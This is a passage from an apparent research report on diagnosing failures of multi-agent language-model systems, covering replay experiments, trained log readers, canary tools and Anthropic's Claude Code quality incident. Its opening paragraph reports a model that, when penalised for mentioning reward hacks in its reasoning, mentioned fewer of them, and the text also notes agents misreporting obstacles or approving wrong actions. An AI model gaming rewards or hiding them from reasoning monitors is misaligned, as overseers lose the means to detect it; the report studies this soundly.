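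In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks at about the same rate throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although it comes from one small run that was not part of any production model. At the end of the penalised run, the model still mentioned almost two-thirds of its hacks, so reading its reasoning would have caught many of them. Dragan and Popa's post cites this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

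Attribution methods that use the agents' explanations have the same weakness. If the records agent confidently describes the lamp order as the kettle order, a model that relies on that description may overlook step 3. A recorded tool result is better evidence because it shows which orders were on the list, whatever the agent wrote about them. But it doesn't show why the agent chose the lamp. To find out whether the position on the list was the cause, the developer would have to rearrange the list and run the agent again.

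## Testing a diagnosis by changing a step and running again

A developer who suspects a step can correct it, let the agent continue from there and see whether the run now succeeds. This is called replay. The definition of a decisive error describes this experiment, but the experts who labelled Who&When imagined it instead of running it. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) automated replay in *DoVer* after finding that many failures have no single responsible step.

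### Failures with several possible causes

Ma and colleagues reviewed the 29 Who&When logs in which Magentic-One attempted GAIA questions, and considered the labelled step uncertain in 14 of them. In nine of those 14, the agents had tried several plans, each of which could go wrong in its own way. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. In five, it was unclear which of two agents was to blame. Some logs had more than one of these problems.

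In one log, the agents had to find an entry in NASA's archive of astronomy pictures. They scrolled through the archive, then tried a calendar, then guessing the web address. While they were using the calendar, the coordinating agent told the browsing agent to click a control that did not exist. The browsing agent clicked something unrelated instead of reporting the problem, so both agents were at fault.

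GPT-5 chose the labelled step in 53% of the 15 clear cases and 7% of the 14 uncertain ones. The gap may exaggerate the effect of bad labels, because the researchers compared the labels with the models' answers during their review and may have checked more closely the labels that the models had missed. Even in five of the 15 clear cases, the labelled step was an error from the content filter of the service that ran the model, not a mistake by the agent.

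The researchers also found that GPT-4o often miscounted the steps. Without numbered messages, it sometimes named a step beyond the end of the log. When it read whole logs, numbering the messages raised its step accuracy from 6.0% to 20.7% on the Magentic-One logs and from 15.3% to 40.5% on the CaptainAgent logs.

### From a suspected step to a new run

DoVer tests a diagnosis in four stages:

1. A language model divides the failed run into "trials", each consisting of a plan and the steps that carry it out.
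2. For each trial, the model names a faulty step and explains what went wrong.
3. The model writes a correction, which is either a new plan or a new instruction from the coordinating agent to another agent.
4. The software restores the system to its state before that step, inserts the correction and lets the agents continue. It does this three times.

The diagnosis is validated if at least two of the three runs succeed. It is refuted if fewer succeed and, in at least two runs, the agents followed the correction but made little progress. If they made progress, it is partially validated. All other results are inconclusive, often because the agents did not carry out the correction.

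For the NASA question, DoVer told the browsing agent to search the archive by date and keyword, and the agents then found the answer. In another case, the diagnosis was that the browsing agent had failed to find a data file. DoVer told the agent to open the file, which the agent had already done, and the new runs failed too.

In one inconclusive case, DoVer told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool to do this. After the researchers added one and improved the agent's handling of PDFs, DoVer solved three cases that had been inconclusive. The agent had failed in those cases because it lacked abilities that better instructions could not supply.

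### How often the corrections worked

The table shows DoVer's results with GPT-4o and how many tasks the agents solved on their first run. The remaining diagnoses in each row were partially validated.

| Tasks | Solved at first | New runs that succeeded | Validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 2 of 28 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, from Who&When | 3 of 29 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
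| GAIA, other easy tasks | 19 of 45 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus (school maths) | 2,186 of 2,400 | 49.0% | not reported | not reported | not reported |

Some of these runs might have succeeded without a correction. Ma and colleagues report no control in which the agents continued from the same point with the original step unchanged. The recovery rate was highest on the kinds of task that the agents usually solved at the first attempt. They had solved 91% of the maths problems, for example. Failures on easier tasks may be easier to repair, but they are also more likely to be bad luck, which a second try would often fix.

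The researchers compared DoVer with two methods that critique a finished run and ask for a better answer. Neither recovered any of the 26 failures on the Who&When GAIA tasks. But both methods started from the end of the failed run, so the comparison doesn't show what the agents would have done if they had retried the suspected step.

The model that wrote the corrections also had the right answer to each question. Its prompt told it not to reveal the answer, but it could still steer the agents towards the right source, so a successful rerun is weaker evidence that the original step caused the failure.

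### Why a few reruns settle little

A rerun can turn out differently even if the tester changes nothing. Models usually choose their words partly at random, web pages and search results change, and a content filter may block one run but not the next. Some actions, such as sending an email or paying a refund, also can't be undone.

A developer can avoid some of these problems by replaying the run on a copy of the database, with recorded results in place of live services. But the recording has results only for calls the agent made the first time. If the refund agent originally opened the lamp order and now opens the kettle order, the log has no result for that call. Replay also requires the system's saved state. The published Who&When logs don't include it, so Ma and colleagues had to collect new failures. Adding the necessary software to a second agent framework took about a thousand lines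 of code and a few days' work.

Even with a perfect copy of the original conditions, three runs are too few to measure a moderate improvement. Suppose the agent would succeed 30% of the time from the suspected step, and a correction raises this to 60%. These are the chances of each result in three independent runs:

| Successes in three runs | At 30% | At 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.3% | 6.4% |
| 1 | 44.1% | 28.8% |
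| 2 | 18.9% | 43.2% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 21.6% |

Under DoVer's two-out-of-three rule, a useless correction would pass 21.6% of the time, and a correction that doubled the success rate would fail 35.2% of the time. Also running the original step three times would help only a little, because the correction that doubled the success rate would do better than the original in just 65% of comparisons.

Ten runs of each version are still too few to tell whether a correction worked. If the original succeeded three times and the corrected version six times, a difference at least that large would occur about 37% of the time even if the correction had no effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of that size at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need about 42 runs of each version. If Ma and colleagues had included a control, their many runs together could have shown whether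 DoVer helps on average, but they couldn't have made the verdict on a single step reliable.

### Using reruns to train a model

Replay can also produce labels for training a model that reads logs. For *AgenTracer* (ICLR 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected runs from six multi-agent systems and labelled more than 2,000 of them in two ways.

For a failed run, DeepSeek-R1 was given the log and the correct answer and proposed a small correction to the first step. The system then reran the rest. If the new run failed, DeepSeek-R1 tried the next step of the original run, continuing until a correction led to success, and that step became the label. For a successful run, the researchers corrupted a step and, if the run then failed, used that step as the label.

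Labelling a step as the mistake after one successful rerun tends to pick steps that are too early, because restarting before the real mistake gives the agent a chance to avoid it. Suppose the mistake is at step 10, and a run restarted from any earlier step has a 10% chance of succeeding by luck. The chance that one of the nine earlier steps is wrongly labelled is 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%. Repeating each rerun would reduce such errors but take more computation.

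The researchers used these labels to train Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning. Half the reward was for naming the right agent and half for naming the right step, with partial credit for a nearby step. The table compares the trained model's step accuracy on Who&When with that of other models. All of the models had access to the correct answers to the original questions.

| Model | CaptainAgent logs | Magentic-One logs |
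|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 4.0% | 1.7% |
| AgenTracer-8B | 42.9% | 20.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.7% | 17.2% |
| GPT-4o with numbered steps (Ma and colleagues) | 40.5% | 20.7% |

Without the answers, AgenTracer-8B scored 37.3% and 20.7% on the two sets of logs. Training made a small model about as accurate as much larger ones. But GPT-4o did almost as well once the steps were numbered, so part of the gain from training may come from better counting. BLADE, a newer method, did better on both sets, even without the answers.

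AgenTracer-8B can find mistakes whose effects appear much later. In one run, the agents had to find the region with the highest infant formula sales in early 2024. Qwen3-8B attributed the failure to a code error at step 6. AgenTracer-8B traced it to step 2, where the browsing agent had downloaded a file with the wrong date. The mistake became clear only at step 11.

### Diagnosing a failure without rerunning it

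Some methods avoid reruns by working from the structure of the log. *AgentTrace* (Wang, 2026) links each action to the agent's previous action, the messages it received and the data it used. The method follows these links backwards from where the error appears and ranks the earlier actions as possible causes. It takes 0.12 seconds per log and makes no calls to a language model.

On 550 synthetic failures, AgentTrace ranked the faulty action first in 94.9% of cases, compared with 68.5% for GPT-4. However, 70% of each action's score depends on its position, such as how far it is from the start and from the error, and position alone gave 87.3% accuracy. Wang had planted 60% of the faults at step 2 or 3, so part of the method's accuracy may come from how the test was built. The method also found 92.7% of the faults planted at step 7 or later, so it doesn't just pick early steps. But the distance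 between a fault and its error may be more predictable in generated logs than in real ones. Wang argues that early decisions do shape what follows, but acknowledges that real failures often have several causes and incomplete logs.

The method also requires knowing where the error appears. The refund log has no error message, so someone would first have to notice that the shop had refunded the wrong item.

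In *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, Cha, Weon and Kang (2026) removed events from recorded runs and measured how much the rest changed. They then trained a small statistical model to predict, without replaying the run, which events had the largest effects. The model used 13 features, such as an event's links to other events and signs of uncertainty. On kinds of log that it had not trained on, the five events it chose included an average of 93% of the events that replay ranked highest. An earlier version that added up weighted features reached 73%.

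This saves reruns but doesn't test the diagnosis. The method also predicts which events matter, and those aren't always mistakes. Removing the list of orders from the refund run would change everything after it, even though the list is correct. Cha and colleagues' replay was deterministic, so their results don't show how well the method would predict the outcomes of real reruns, which vary. They recommend using it to choose which steps to replay when a developer can replay only a few, and found that replay itself was more accurate when more replays were allowed.

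They also trained a version on Who&When's labels. It found 36.5% of the labelled steps in the CaptainAgent logs and 24.1% in the Magentic-One logs, using features such as a step's position and length. Choosing the longest step found 19.0% in the Magentic-One logs, the same share as Claude Sonnet 4 found when it wasn't given the correct answers. A method can therefore score fairly well on this benchmark without analysing what the agents did wrong.

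### Finding the rule behind the wrong refund

In the refund example, the records agent opened the lamp order at step 3 when the customer wanted a refund for a kettle. Replay can confirm that this step mattered. If the list of orders stays the same, the unedited run refunds the lamp every time, because the agent always opens the first order. With step 3 corrected, the run refunds the kettle. Five runs of each version would be enough here, since five failures without the correction and five successes with it would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

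But correcting step 3 would repair the run whether the agent always opens the first order, the oldest or the cheapest, or just misunderstood "kettle" this once, so the repair doesn't show which of these caused the mistake. A shortcut is a rule that the agent follows in many runs, so the developer has to compare runs to find it.

Suppose the developer checks 200 recent refunds:

| Customers | Refunds | Correct |
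|---|---|---|
| One order | 80 | 80 |
| Two orders, the right one first | 60 | 60 |
| Two orders, the right one second | 60 | 0 |

The overall success rate of 70% does not show this pattern. The comparison suggests that the agent opens the first order, but if the shop always lists the oldest order first, the agent might be choosing by date. The developer can test this with a matched perturbation, which changes one cue and keeps everything else the same. For ten customers with two orders each, the developer runs the agent once with the usual list and once with the two orders swapped, keeping their dates and prices the same. An agent that goes by date would open the same order both times, while one that goes by position would open the top order in all 20 runs. An agent choosing at random would open the top order every time in only about one in a million such tests.

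Gu and colleagues' renaming test works the same way, with the name of a tool as the cue. A developer can also use a matched test to check a repair. If the developer has repaired the records agent by telling it to compare every order with the request, its choice should no longer change when the orders swap places, and its accuracy for customers with two orders should rise.

### Planting tools to reveal a habit

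Developers can also add something to a test that would attract an agent with a particular weakness. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, planted altered copies of real tools, called canaries. Each canary has one kind of flaw, so the one an agent chooses suggests what mistake it made.

They tested eight models on 120 tasks involving weather, maths, files, search and databases. The table shows how often the agents called each kind of canary, as an average across six commercial models and separately for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

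| Flaw in the planted tool | Commercial models | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims more power than the task needs | 21.6% | 19.7% |
| Requires a login that its description omits | 9.4% | 20.9% |
| Covers only one fixed case, such as one city | 2.7% | 10.6% |
| Returns old stored data | 2.1% | 14.4% |
| Is marked as an outdated version | 0.9% | 25.5% |
| Requires a key that the agent doesn't have | 0.8% | 24.5% |

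For example, when GPT-4.1 had to convert five miles to kilometres, it called "advanced_convert_units", a tool advertised as having "research-grade" accuracy, instead of the ordinary conversion tool. GPT-4.1 called canaries of this kind in 57.9% of the tasks that included one. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most resistant model overall. Canaries made up an average of 1.0% of its tool calls per task, compared with 31.1% for GPT-4.1 and 37.8% for Llama.

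Some canaries identify a weakness more clearly than others. An agent that calls a tool without the required key has overlooked information in the tool's definition, but one that calls a tool with an undisclosed login requirement could hardly have known about it. Choosing the "advanced" converter shows a preference for impressive descriptions, but the choice may be reasonable if the tool costs no more and the agent can't check the claim. The study also lacks harmless copies with ordinary descriptions, which would show how often agents choose a copy for no particular reason.

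Anand and Chattaraj checked whether strong models avoided the canaries by spotting telltale phrases such as "research-grade", which they replaced with milder ones. The average rate of canary calls barely changed for the three most advanced models, from 7.9% to 7.5%. GPT-4.1's rate for tools that claimed extra power fell from 57.9% to 49.2%. Boastful wording can both warn an agent and attract it, so this test can't fully separate the two effects. The small change for GPT-4.1 suggests that it prefers such tools even when their descriptions are less boastful.

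The developer could run a similar test on the checker in the refund team, which approved the lamp without comparing it with the request. This would mean giving the checker obviously wrong orders to check in a test account and counting how many it approves. If it approves them all, correcting only the records agent would leave the checker's fault in place.

### A product failure with three causes

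In spring 2026, users complained that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces the problem to three changes in the software around the model:

- **Reasoning effort.** On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium to reduce delays. It reversed this on April 7.
- **Missing reasoning.** On March 26, it began deleting old reasoning when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the deletion repeat on every later turn, so the agent lost track of why it had made earlier choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.
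- **Shorter replies.** On April 16, it added limits on the length of the agent's messages to the system prompt. It removed them on April 20 after finding that they made the agent's code worse.

The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general but inconsistent decline. Anthropic's staff at first found it hard to distinguish the complaints from normal variation, and they did not reproduce the problems in their own use and tests. The deletion bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to notice. It had also passed code reviews and automated tests, and finding the cause took more than a week. InfoQ (2026), a software news site, reports that staff were also using different versions of the product from the public.

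Anthropic credits users who sent feedback or posted specific examples that its staff could reproduce. The staff also removed lines from the system prompt and ran a broader set of tests to measure each line's effect. This is the same method as a matched perturbation, with a line of the prompt as the cue. In one test, the length limits caused a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

A drop that small is hard to detect. If it means a fall from 60% to 57%, a developer would need about 4,200 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Running both versions on the same tasks can reduce that number.

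InfoQ describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. By comparing sessions, Laurenzo found that the agent had shifted from researching code before editing it to editing first, a change that one log could not have revealed. Anthropic's account points to the harness and its settings, though the shift could look like a shortcut the model had learned. Anthropic had to examine and reverse its own changes to find the causes, which the audit could not identify.
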